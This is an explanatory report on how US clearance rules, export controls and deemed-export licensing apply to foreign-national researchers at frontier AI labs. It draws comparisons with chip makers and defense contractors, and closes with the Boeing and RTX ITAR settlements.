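# Foreign-national researchers and security clearance eligibility at frontier AI labs

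## Clearances, citizenship and export law for non-citizen researchers

A security clearance is a decision by the US government that a person may see classified information up to a stated level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold one. Many researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are foreign nationals. The citizenship rule doesn't affect most of them today, because building a commercial model is largely unclassified work. It starts to matter when a lab takes on a classified contract, or when the government wants a lab's researchers to help with a classified problem. The Institute for Law & AI studied how federal agencies could call up outside AI specialists in an emergency. It concluded that such work will often require clearances, and that the citizenship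 rule would then exclude a significant portion of the AI experts in America.

Export law is separate from the clearance system and extends to unclassified work. It also treats permanent residents (green card holders) very differently than the clearance system does.

### Who can hold a clearance

The citizenship rule comes from *Executive Order 12968*, which President Bill Clinton signed in August 1995. Under section 3.1, agencies may find a person eligible for access to classified information only if that person is a US citizen, the government has completed an investigation, and the person's history "affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States", along with honesty, discretion and freedom from conflicting allegiances. Officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, which means against the applicant. To see particular information, an eligible person must also have a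 demonstrated need to know it and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The order's definition of "employee" includes the staff of government contractors, so these rules apply to a researcher at a private contractor as much as to a civil servant.

The same section forbids discrimination by national origin. The citizenship rule doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since a naturalized US citizen born in Tehran or Shanghai meets it as fully as someone born in Ohio. Origin can still affect the decision through relatives and property abroad.

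The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a federal regulation at 32 CFR Part 117, sets out how private companies meet these requirements. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each run the program for their own contractors. Contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. They must also check documents from anyone who claims citizenship, and a naturalization certificate is as acceptable as a birth certificate.

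The NISPOM also prevents a lab from clearing its citizen researchers in case it later takes on secret work. A contractor may request clearances only for the minimum number of people its classified contracts need, and may not use requests to build up "a cache of cleared employees". The NISPOM does let an agency give a citizen temporary access before the full investigation ends, normally for no more than a year, but the agency cannot do this for a non-citizen.

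### Dual citizenship and foreign relatives

Citizenship makes an applicant eligible to be considered for a clearance but does not guarantee one. Adjudicators, the officials who decide each case, apply the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. Its thirteen guidelines cover matters from debt to drug use, and adjudicators weigh them together in what SEAD 4 calls the "whole-person concept". Two of the thirteen matter most to naturalized citizens.

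Guideline B concerns foreign influence. A parent, friend or business partner abroad counts against an applicant if the contact creates a heightened risk of exploitation, pressure or coercion. So can a housemate, whatever the housemate's nationality, and so can substantial property or investments in another country. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, and in particular whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. Several things can offset the concern:

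- the relatives' country, positions and activities make it unlikely that the applicant would ever have to choose between them and the United States;
- the applicant has such deep and long-standing ties in the United States that officials can expect any conflict to end in its favor;
- the contact is casual and infrequent.

A brother who works in a Chinese ministry raises far more concern than a mother who is a retired teacher in Ottawa, though neither automatically disqualifies an applicant. The guideline leaves much to judgment, so two applicants with similar families could get different results.

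Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers dual citizenship. Holding a second citizenship or using its rights does not by itself disqualify a US citizen. An adjudicator needs objective evidence of a conflict with US interests or of an attempt at concealment. Applicants can run into trouble by failing to report a foreign passport when required, failing to use their US passport when entering or leaving the country, or taking a post in a foreign government. The guideline also lists applying for another country's citizenship among the conditions that "may be disqualifying", although the paragraph above that list includes the same act among those that do not disqualify on their own. The sensible reading is that adjudicators may ask about it but need something more before they refuse a clearance.

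These rules used to be stricter. Until October 2008, a person seeking access to intelligence information generally needed immediate family members who were all US citizens, and a senior official could make an exception only for a compelling need. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Eases Clearance Restrictions on Foreign Ties* (2008) described that requirement as a long-standing obstacle to hiring linguists and regional experts. The foreign preference rule, Guideline C, was loosened later, and ClearanceJobs (2017), a trade site for people with clearances, called its rewriting the only major change from eight years of review. The Defense Security Service, the Pentagon's industrial security office, explained in *ISL 2019-01* (2019) that contractors no longer routinely had to hold or destroy the foreign passports of dual citizens.

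SEAD 4 is still in force. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contested contractor cases, applied it in a 2026 decision against an applicant. The applicant had completed the security questionnaire in May 2024 and received the government's statement of reasons seventeen months later, in October 2025. The Department of Energy (2017) wrote the same guidelines into its regulations on access to classified matter and special nuclear material, so a lab's citizen employees face the same criteria whether the work is for the Pentagon or for a nuclear laboratory.

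### The company's own clearance

No employee of a contractor can see classified information until the company itself has a clearance. This is usually called a facility clearance, and its formal name is an "entity eligibility determination for access to classified information" (32 CFR § 117.9). A company cannot apply for one itself. A government agency with a contract to award, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company and show a real need for access.

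The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It must also fill three posts with people who hold clearances at the company's own level:

- the senior management official, who is accountable for running the facility and cannot delegate that accountability;
- the facility security officer, who supervises the protection of classified material;
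- the insider threat official, who runs the program for detecting employees who might leak or steal.

All three must be US citizens, except in exceptional circumstances. In many companies the senior management official is the chief executive, so the nationality of one or two people at the top can decide whether the whole company is eligible. The rule makes sense because these officials would read classified threat reports and act on them, and they could be held accountable for very little if they could not read the reports.

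The rules are more flexible for other people with power over the company. Under the NISPOM, the company must list anyone with a majority interest, or with authority to influence its management or its classified work. The supervising agency can require each of them to hold a clearance or let the company formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board adopts a resolution stating that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position from which they could adversely affect the company's classified contracts. A non-citizen co-founder could stay on a lab's board this way. The statement about the person's position might be harder to make for a non-citizen chief scientist who decides which models the government gets. If the agency required a clearance, a non-citizen could not get one.

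If a foreign investor has the power to direct a company's decisions in a way that could expose secrets or harm a classified contract, the company stays ineligible until it adopts measures that satisfy the agency.

These rules do not limit how many foreign nationals a cleared company may employ. A lab could have citizens in the three required posts, a small team of citizens on the classified contract, and researchers from forty countries on its other work. It could also put the classified work in a subsidiary. The agency would then consider parent and subsidiary separately, and if the parent also needed a clearance, it would have to be at the same level as the subsidiary's or higher. A limited facility clearance is also available for a single, narrowly defined contract, but the sponsoring agency must show a compelling need and accept the risk in writing.

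### The Limited Access Authorization

A non-citizen can get access to classified information only through a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most defense contractors, states explicitly that an LAA is not a clearance. An LAA lets the holder see only specified information, classified no higher than Secret. It covers one program or project, and DCSA cancels it when that work ends.

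Section 2.6 of Executive Order 12968 allows an agency to give a non-citizen limited access to classified information if the agency has compelling reasons and the person has special expertise. The person may not see information classified above the level that the United States has decided it could release to their current country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. Only the agency head or a designated senior official can make exceptions, and only for substantial national security interests.

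The NISPOM's rules for contractors are narrower still. The person must have unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, and there must be no readily available citizen who has or could get a clearance. A senior official at the agency that owns the contract must approve the request before the supervising agency can grant it. *DODI 5200.02*, the Pentagon's instruction on personnel security, likewise presents the arrangement as an exception for expertise that no such citizen can provide. This test is hard for an AI lab to pass because, even if its Canadian researcher is the best in the world at finding a certain kind of flaw in a model, the lab will usually also employ an American who is quite good at it.

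Then there is the list of what an LAA cannot open, and for AI work it may matter more than the Secret ceiling. It excludes:

- Top Secret information;
- Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, the legal categories for nuclear weapons information;
- intelligence information;
- communications security information, such as material on government encryption;
- anything that the government has not cleared for release to the person's own country;
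- secrets that other governments have supplied;
- NATO information, unless the person is a citizen of a NATO member, that country certifies their clearance, and the work is for a specific NATO contract.

A foreign national with an LAA would be excluded from two of the conversations a lab would most want to have with the government in secret. One would involve intelligence about which foreign services are trying to steal the lab's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The other would be about whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, and a serious test of that would probably involve Restricted Data.

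There seems to be no public figure for how many people hold an LAA, and neither the NISPOM nor DCSA's guidance includes a count. The regulation limits LAAs to "rare circumstances", and given the conditions, there is little reason to doubt that they are rare.

### Export law draws a different line

Two sets of export rules matter to a lab. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related technical data. Both can apply to unclassified information.

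Both also divide people into U.S. persons and foreign persons. A U.S. person is a citizen, a permanent resident, or someone the United States has granted refugee status or asylum. Everyone else is a foreign person, including an employee on a work visa who has lived in California for ten years.

The distinction matters inside an office because of the deemed export rule. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that, under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. If sending a controlled design to India would need a licence, an engineer in San Francisco would also need one to show it to an Indian colleague on a work visa.

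Export law treats permanent residents like citizens, while the clearance system treats them like any other foreigners. "Foreign national", in its everyday sense, includes permanent residents, but "foreign person" does not, so a restriction on foreign nationals can affect many more employees than a restriction on foreign persons.

It is less clear that an AI lab holds much controlled technology. A Just Security article argues that a model's outputs can sometimes qualify, judged one exchange at a time, so a researcher who tests an unreleased model on chemical weapons or cyberattacks might receive controlled information by reading the answers. The lab may not know beforehand whether an answer would fall under the EAR or the ITAR. This is a legal argument by advocates of a particular compliance scheme, and they accept that most employees will never need access to controlled information. The government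 went further than their argument requires in June 2026, when BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, including those in the United States. BIS lifted the requirement later that month.

### Three researchers under each rule

The table shows what information three hypothetical colleagues on the same team may receive. The first was born in Canada, has only Canadian nationality and is in the United States on a work visa. The second was born in China, remains a Chinese citizen and has a green card. The third was born in India and has become a US citizen. Every column except the one on clearances covers unclassified information.

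| Researcher | Status in export law | Security clearance | EAR technology | ITAR technical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian on a work visa | Foreign person | No. An LAA is possible, up to Secret | Often without a licence; some technology needs one | Only with State Department authorization |
| Chinese-born permanent resident | U.S. person | No. An LAA is possible on paper, but would open almost nothing | Yes, without a licence | Yes, without a licence |
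| Indian-born naturalized citizen | U.S. person | Yes, if a classified contract requires it and the adjudicators approve | Yes, without a licence | Yes, without a licence |

The Canadian has the best chance of an LAA because the United States shares a good deal of classified information with Canada and Canada belongs to NATO. Under export law, her position depends on the technology. The EAR contain exceptions that let nationals of partner countries receive certain controlled technology without a licence. The ITAR are stricter, and another nationality, even a former one, could complicate her case. One ITAR provision, section 126.18, lets employers rely on a government clearance or on screening for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Just Security offers it as a model for AI labs, but it applies to employees of approved recipients abroad, so a lab in California could not use the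 provision itself.

Because the second researcher has a green card, her employer can give her unclassified technical data on a missile guidance system without an export licence, yet she cannot read a memo marked Confidential. An LAA would not help much, since it would cover only information the United States would release to China, and investigators would struggle to check any part of the last ten years that she spent there. If she were still on a work visa, her employer would need an individual licence to share EAR-controlled technology with her, because no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the State Department has a policy of refusing licences for ITAR data.

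The naturalized citizen can in principle receive everything. India does not let its citizens keep their nationality after taking another, so Guideline C is unlikely to be a problem for him. Under Guideline B, adjudicators would consider his parents in Bangalore and the flat he owns there, looking at how close the contact is, what his parents do and how much of his life is now in the United States. He also cannot apply until his lab has a sponsor and a contract that requires his access. Until then he has no clearance either, and on an ordinary day he may see exactly the same material as his Chinese-born colleague.

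## Deemed-export licences in the chip industry

American chip makers have worked under the deemed export rule for three decades, which makes them the closest commercial precedent for the frontier labs. They sell mostly to civilian customers, the EAR control much of what their engineers know, and they recruit heavily abroad. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that India was by far the most common country of origin among green card applicants in every part of the chip supply chain, followed by China.

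The comparison is imperfect because BIS publishes a list of controlled chip technology, with technical thresholds, but no such list covers most of an AI lab's work. A chip maker can therefore usually work out before hiring someone whether that person will need a licence.

### The 1994 rule and the attempt to replace it

The deemed export rule took its present form in 1994. Before then, disclosing information to a foreigner inside the United States counted as an export only if the speaker knew or intended that the information would go abroad. The Commerce Department dropped that condition, so the disclosure alone counted as an export.

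Ten years later the department's inspector general audited the system and found the controls weak. Among other changes, the auditors wanted BIS to go by country of birth, so that an engineer born in Iran would count as Iranian even after becoming Canadian. BIS proposed tougher rules in 2005. Companies and universities objected that their research would suffer if they lost access to knowledgeable foreigners, according to FreightWaves' *Committee begins tackling U.S. deemed export policy*. BIS withdrew the proposal in 2006 and handed the problem to a committee of twelve people from business and academia.

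The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) opens with a remark by McGeorge Bundy, the former national security advisor, that people who guard their toothbrushes and diamonds with equal zeal will probably lose fewer toothbrushes and more diamonds. The committee, led by Norman Augustine, a retired head of Lockheed Martin, thought BIS was guarding many things that mattered little to security. According to beSpacific's *Final Report of the Deemed Export Advisory Committee*, its principal conclusion was that the regime "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose" and that the government should replace it. The committee reasoned that information and people moved too freely and that other economies had caught up. It also said that other countries readily supplied many of the listed items, according to Physics Today's *Deemed export controls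 expected to be eased*. It recommended a much shorter list, limited to the critical parts of the few exports that could pose real threats.

The committee also reconsidered which country should count in deciding whether a foreign national needs a licence. Burns (2007), writing on an export-law blog, found its analysis sensible but noted that the report acknowledged the exemption for green card holders without making clear whether it should continue, or whether they should face the same questions about birthplace and former residence as other foreign nationals.

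Many business groups did not welcome the report, even though it strongly criticized the rule. The National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008) announced a letter in which twelve organizations questioned whether the recommendations were practical. The Bureau of Industry and Security told the committee the same month that some of the proposals would need support from other agencies. Foreign researchers in 2026 still face essentially the same rule that the committee wanted to replace.

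### One engineer's licence

Suppose a company in Oregon wants to hire a Chinese citizen to help design processors. It must consider export licensing before he arrives, because any employer petitioning for an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, must certify on the form whether the worker will need an export licence.

The company starts by classifying the technology. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a five-character code and a set of technical parameters. What matters for an employee is the classification of the information he will see, which can differ from that of the finished product. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, set out how the list stood in October 2020:

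| Chip type | Did the list restrict sending the chip to China? | Did it restrict the related technical data? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processors (CPUs) | No | Yes |
| Graphics processors (GPUs), the main chips for training AI | No | No |
| Field-programmable gate arrays, which customers can rewire after purchase | Yes | Yes |

At that time, a company could ship a CPU to a customer in Shenzhen without a licence under the list, but needed one to show the technical data behind it to a Chinese engineer in its own office. A graphics-chip company might not have needed a licence to show its Chinese engineers the equivalent data.

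Object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, falls outside the deemed export rule, so the engineer may be able to use a design program whose source code he is not allowed to read. A company that is unsure of a classification can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for one, but this can take longer than getting a licence. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* gives an average response time of 201 days for such requests.

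The EAR determine a person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer had moved from Shanghai to Vancouver and become Canadian, BIS would treat him as Canadian. Under the ITAR, every citizenship he holds or has ever held counts, along with any foreign permanent residency, so his former Chinese nationality would still matter. A company whose chips have both civilian and military versions could therefore need no licence for him to work on one project and have little hope of getting one for another.

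The company then checks whether a licence exception applies. The exceptions for nationals of partner countries do not cover this engineer, who is a Chinese citizen, so the company will probably have to apply for a licence.

According to Just Security, a deemed-export licence application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The employer also describes its safeguards, usually in a technology control plan, which sets out written procedures for keeping people away from what they are not allowed to see. When Physics Today wrote about the system, each controlled technology required a separate licence, so moving to a different project could mean applying again.

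A BIS licensing officer checks the application and can refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the think tank CSIS, reports that those agencies have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a more senior committee. In fiscal year 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases of all kinds, and 45 went on to the senior committee. The clock stops in only a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

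BIS can make the safeguards a condition of the licence. Until it approves the licence, the employer must keep the engineer away from the controlled work. The employer can still hire and pay him, and he can read published papers, use compiled tools or join a project that involves no controlled technology. A large company may have plenty of other work for him, but if he is a specialist hired to fix one particular design, a wait of several months could defeat the purpose of hiring him.

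### Published work and fundamental research

The EAR do not apply to information already published without restrictions on further distribution, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. They also exclude fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

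These exclusions allow American universities to run laboratories with students from around the world. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* reported in 2018 that Stanford, Harvard and MIT declined export-controlled work as a matter of policy, so that no student would be excluded. But a company that brings its own controlled data to a joint project needs the government's permission to share it with foreign researchers, which can take months.

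A company's research can also qualify for the fundamental research exclusion if the company intends to publish it and is free to do so, but trade secrets do not qualify. If an AI lab posts a paper on a new training method, export law allows all its researchers to read it, whatever their nationality. If the lab keeps the method secret, foreign researchers need a licence to see it only if an export control covers that method. Secrecy makes commercial sense for a lab, but it exposes more of the lab's work to any control the government adds later.

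### Licence numbers and waiting times

The number of deemed-export licences has never been large relative to the foreign workforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* counted 1,016 cases that year, down from 1,026 the year before, and attributed the drop to weaker hiring. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) reports that BIS denied three of 482 licences for Chinese nationals in 2020, or about 0.6%.

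This very low denial rate is an incomplete measure of how restrictive licensing is. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* explains that applying is slow and expensive, so companies mostly don't apply unless they expect approval. The figures therefore omit cases where a company decides against hiring someone because the licence looks doubtful. Denials also exclude applications that BIS returns without a decision, which are much more common than denials in its overall totals.

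Recent figures are harder to find. In April 2024, an index page from the Bureau of Industry and Security listed separate deemed-export statistics only up to 2022, and the licensing totals in the bureau's annual reports combine licences for employees with licences for shipments of goods. The table uses those combined totals, taken from the bureau's fiscal 2022 and 2023 reports and its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

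| Period | Applications processed | Approved | Returned without action | Denied | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 37 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 13% | 2% | 38 |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 62 |

China is a harder case than average. Shepardson, covering congressional testimony by the head of BIS for Reuters, reported that 69.9% of applications involving China were approved in fiscal 2022 and that the average wait was about 77 days. Those applications include sales to Chinese companies, some of them under special restrictions, so the approval rate is a poor guide to the chances of an engineer already living in Oregon. The waiting time may be a better guide, since much of the delay comes from consulting several agencies.

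BIS considers 62 days a good result, well inside the 90-day statutory benchmark in a year when the government shut down for 43 days. But companies in the CSIS survey reported much longer waits than BIS's 38-day average for 2023, though the sample leaned toward chip-related exports. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, even for certain chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan.

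Some in Congress want BIS to be tougher. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) complained of a "fossilized licensing bureaucracy" with a free-trade mentality and wanted officials to be more willing to refuse licences for technology going to adversaries. The complaint was about exports in general, but an official who acted on it would presumably also examine employees' applications more closely.

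BIS also checks for companies that should have applied and didn't. Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported more than 658 visits in 2020 to check compliance with the deemed export rule.

### The slowdown of 2018 and 2019

Licence approvals for Chinese nationals began to slow in 2018. According to Lin's *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals*, a KrASIA summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, approvals that had usually taken a few weeks were taking six to eight months. The delays affected hundreds of jobs at large chip makers, including Intel, Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries, and companies lost candidates they regarded as critical. At about the same time, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was telling reporters that China alone could not supply enough chip talent and that his company had to search for it worldwide.

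The estimate of hundreds of jobs came from unnamed people in the industry, who had an interest in faster approvals. There seems to be no official count. But there is little doubt that licensing became stricter, since Khan (2020) also described a stricter licensing policy for Chinese employees as part of a wider tightening of chip controls.

Delay seems to have done more damage than refusal. The count of refusals leaves out applications approved after eight months and those the company withdraws because the candidate has taken another job. Companies may therefore have had good reason to complain even though BIS refused only three licences for Chinese nationals in 2020. A candidate choosing between two offers will worry more about spending most of a year unable to do the work than about a 1% risk of refusal.

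Companies made the same complaint in 2026. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed companies for the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China. Seven of the 20 companies that answered the relevant question (35%) cited delays in deemed-export licences. Companies described unjustified rejections, trouble recruiting foreign nationals and projects they could not fully staff. The survey shows that the problem still exists, but it gives little indication of how common it is, because the sample is small and comes from an organization that lobbies for easier trade.

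### Employees under the 2022 and 2023 chip rules

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The new licence requirements also covered the related technology and source code. If BIS had applied them to deemed exports, as it usually does, chip companies would have needed licences for many of their Chinese employees in the United States.

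BIS chose to exclude deemed exports from the requirements the regulation added, along with deemed reexports, the equivalent disclosures to foreign staff abroad. A company could therefore show newly controlled chip technology to a Chinese engineer in California without a licence, though it needed one to send the same technology to Shanghai. Older controls stayed in place, so sharing technology they covered with that engineer still required a licence.

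The reasons appear in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). BIS officials told the auditors that access to foreign talent did more for national security than the exclusion put at risk. Licensing could weaken the companies' innovation and technological lead, which the controls were supposed to protect. BIS also pointed out that:

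- the government already screens visa applicants for the risk of illicit technology transfer;
- companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their own designs, and generally limit access and vet staff;
- sending the technology to China remains illegal without a licence, whoever does it;
- a deemed-export licence would not make it impossible for an employee to break that law.

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy had cleared the decision, and the National Security Council had taken part in the deliberations.

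The inspector general did not dispute the exclusion but warned in October 2023 that BIS had done too little about the resulting risk. BIS responded by asking for public comments when it revised the chip rules later that month. Most commenters supported the exclusion. They predicted that licensing would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced people from their jobs and disrupt planning. BIS kept the exclusion and, at first, declined to write a plan for reducing the risk.

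The auditors were dissatisfied, with some justification. BIS had asked the public whether to keep the exclusion, which is a different question from how to prevent leaks under it. BIS also relied on companies' internal controls but had no program to assess whether they worked. In August 2024 it accepted the recommendation to do more and said it planned further outreach to the companies.

BIS's last argument is sound but limited. The lack of a licence for his desk job will not stop an engineer who is willing to commit a serious crime by smuggling a design to China. But licensing adds a review of his background before he gets access, and conditions that his employer must follow. BIS could impose conditions without the review by setting minimum safeguards for every company that uses the exclusion. That would have answered much of the auditors' concern without making anyone wait for a licence.

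### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

The Biden administration extended the export rules to AI models in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule is best known for limiting how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also controlled the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations.

It is unclear how the rule would have worked for a lab's own foreign researchers. BIS's case for exempting chip engineers applies equally to people who train models, since labs also depend on foreign talent and have every reason to protect their secrets. But stolen weights are easier to exploit than a stolen chip design, because the model is already finished and needs only computers to run, whereas the chip must still be made in one of the world's few advanced factories. A government that trusted employees with chip designs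 could therefore reasonably hesitate to trust them with weights.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In its annual report, BIS called the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have suffocated the global AI industry. The report lists the rescission as a press release, with no Federal Register citation, and in June 2026 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the position as a policy of non-enforcement. By then BIS had imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic, which, unlike the earlier rule, did not exempt the company's own foreign employees.

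## How defense contractors separate work by nationality

Defense contractors face a harder version of the chip makers' problem because they work under the stricter ITAR and many make military and civilian products in the same buildings. A company may want to hire an Indian engineer to work on airliners while people one floor up design parts for fighter jets. To employ her lawfully, it has to keep the fighter drawings away from her. The company's written procedures for this are called a technology control plan.

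### What a technology control plan contains

BIS expects employers to submit a plan with each deemed-export licence application. Its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) tell the employer to describe how it will keep the licensed technology from other foreign persons who have neither a licence nor an exception, including the engineer's colleagues.

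BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, last updated before 2013, list six elements that officials look for: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The ITAR have no such list. The University of South Alabama says in its guidance that the ITAR largely leave the exact measures unspecified, and it recommends a template based on BIS's elements.

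A hypothetical company in Connecticut makes cockpit radios, one model for airliners and another for military jets. It has 600 employees, including 40 engineers who are foreign persons.

Management commitment usually starts with a policy statement that the chief executive signs. A named export control officer who can hold up a project is more useful. But the signed policy will have little effect if that officer reports to the manager of the military radio program, who is six weeks late on a delivery.

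The military radio project has its own floor, with separate test benches, printers and meeting rooms. Badge readers admit only people on the project's list. The floor is separate because BIS treats looking at equipment as receiving technology if looking reveals that technology, and the ITAR contain a similar rule. A foreign engineer who walks past an open radio on a bench could therefore, in principle, receive an export. The same applies to visitors, so the host reports each guest's nationality in advance and stays with the guest throughout.

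Information security probably matters most, since engineers mainly exchange drawings through servers. The company keeps the military designs in a separate repository and marks each file with the regulation that covers it. To open a file, an employee of any seniority must be on the project's list and must either be a U.S. person or hold a licence. If the company stores the drawings in a commercial cloud, the provider's technicians may be able to reach them, so it rents a cloud region that only U.S. persons administer.

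Defense contractors screen personnel to establish who is a U.S. person, check names against the government's restricted-party lists, and produce the roster for each project. Ohio University's *Technology Control Plan* page asks for the identity and nationality of every participant, and for security measures that continue after the project ends. Discrimination law limits how an employer may collect and use this information.

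The roster also goes out of date. A deemed-export licence is valid only while the employee has a valid visa and work permit, and BIS requires employers to report any change each year. BIS notes that employers often report "no change" when a document has expired.

Much of the training is for U.S. persons, because they can break the rules by forwarding an email or sketching on a whiteboard that unauthorized colleagues can see. A licensed foreign employee must also certify in writing that he understands the licence conditions and will not pass the technology on without authorization. To check its own compliance, a company compares the roster with the server logs, tries a few doors and checks a sample of files for the right markings. If it finds a violation, it can report it voluntarily, which may reduce the penalty.

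A licence can set detailed limits on what one person may learn. *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals*, an older BIS document, includes standard conditions for chip designers. Under these conditions, an engineer could receive only the minimum technology the job needed. He could work on circuits for commercial products but not on radiation-hardened ones, and could not see design data more advanced than the 65-nanometer generation. He was also barred from "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for neural networks. His employer had to turn each condition into folder permissions and monitor his use of powerful computers to make sure he did only job-related work on them.

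Classified work can add a second restriction. The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, required a control plan from cleared companies under certain foreign-ownership arrangements and could require one from others. The plan had to prevent unauthorized non-citizens, including employees and visitors, from accessing classified and export-controlled information. At the Connecticut company, a permanent resident could therefore work on the military radio's unclassified drawings but would have to leave the room when her colleagues discussed a classified part of the design.

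### Foreign employees under the ITAR

If the company wants a foreign engineer to work on the military radio, it must apply to the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC). DDTC's *Licensing of Foreign Persons Employed by a U.S. Person* (2012) reduced the application to a single form, the DSP-5. Previously, DDTC had sometimes required a separate agreement as well. According to the law firm Barley, classified technical data needs a different form, and a foreign employee without a licence must be kept away from all ITAR data. DDTC treats a licensed engineer as an employee of the American company, but his access to technology remains limited.

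The State Department's policy of refusing licences for China effectively prevents the company from getting one for a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The company can employ him on the airliner radio but must keep him away from the military one.

The ITAR are more flexible about employees of foreign companies. Section 126.18 lets a British manufacturer that lawfully receives American technical data share unclassified data with many of its employees from other countries without asking DDTC each time. The current text, eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, offers two routes. The first covers regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They generally have to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

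The second route is for employers whose own country's laws prevent them from using the first. The employee needs either a security clearance from the host government, or a nondisclosure agreement and screening by the employer for "substantive contacts" with countries under the denial policy. These contacts include:

- regular travel to such a country, or a residence there;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
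- business relationships with people from there, or a salary or other continuing payment from there;
- continued allegiance to the country, or other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

The State Department added the second route in 2011. It cited the administrative burden of the old rules and their conflict with foreign human rights laws, including privacy and labor laws, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011). Allied countries' limits on sorting employees by origin thus helped produce a test based on a person's contacts.

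Under the rule, nationality alone does not prohibit access. But the rule presumes that anyone who has substantive contacts with people from China and certain other countries poses a risk of diversion, unless DDTC decides otherwise. Suppose an engineer in Toronto was born in Chengdu, phones her parents there every week and visits them each New Year. On a plain reading, her continuing contact with Chinese nationals and her regular travel to China both count as substantive contacts. DDTC calls the standard discretionary, so her employer might clear her, but a cautious one might not. The test is more helpful to someone who left China as a child and has no remaining ties there.

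### Boeing and RTX

In 2024 the State Department settled with two of the largest American contractors over ITAR violations, many of which involved foreign employees. Both companies had disclosed the violations voluntarily.

| | Boeing | RTX |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement announced | February 2024 | August 2024 |
| Violations | 199 | 750 |
| Civil penalty | $51 million | $200 million |
| Part suspended to pay for better compliance | $24 million | $100 million |

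The State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* to Boeing attributes 127 of the 199 violations to transfers to foreign employees and contractors. The most serious involved the Boeing Library System, the company's digital store of technical documents. Between 2013 and 2017, three Chinese employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded ITAR-controlled files from it on 25 occasions. The files' subjects included the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter, the E-3 radar aircraft and two air-launched missiles.

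Employees and contractors in 18 other countries, including Canada, India, Japan and Russia, made another 80 unauthorized downloads between 2013 and 2018. The letter does not give the number of people involved. Boeing could not determine where one of the documents had gone. After reviewing the files, the government concluded that some of the exports to China had harmed national security and that one to Russia could have done so.

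These employees worked abroad, so the letter describes ordinary exports more than deemed exports. But the weakness would have been the same in a Seattle office. A shared library held files that should have been closed to most of the company's foreign staff, and its controls did not stop those employees from opening them.

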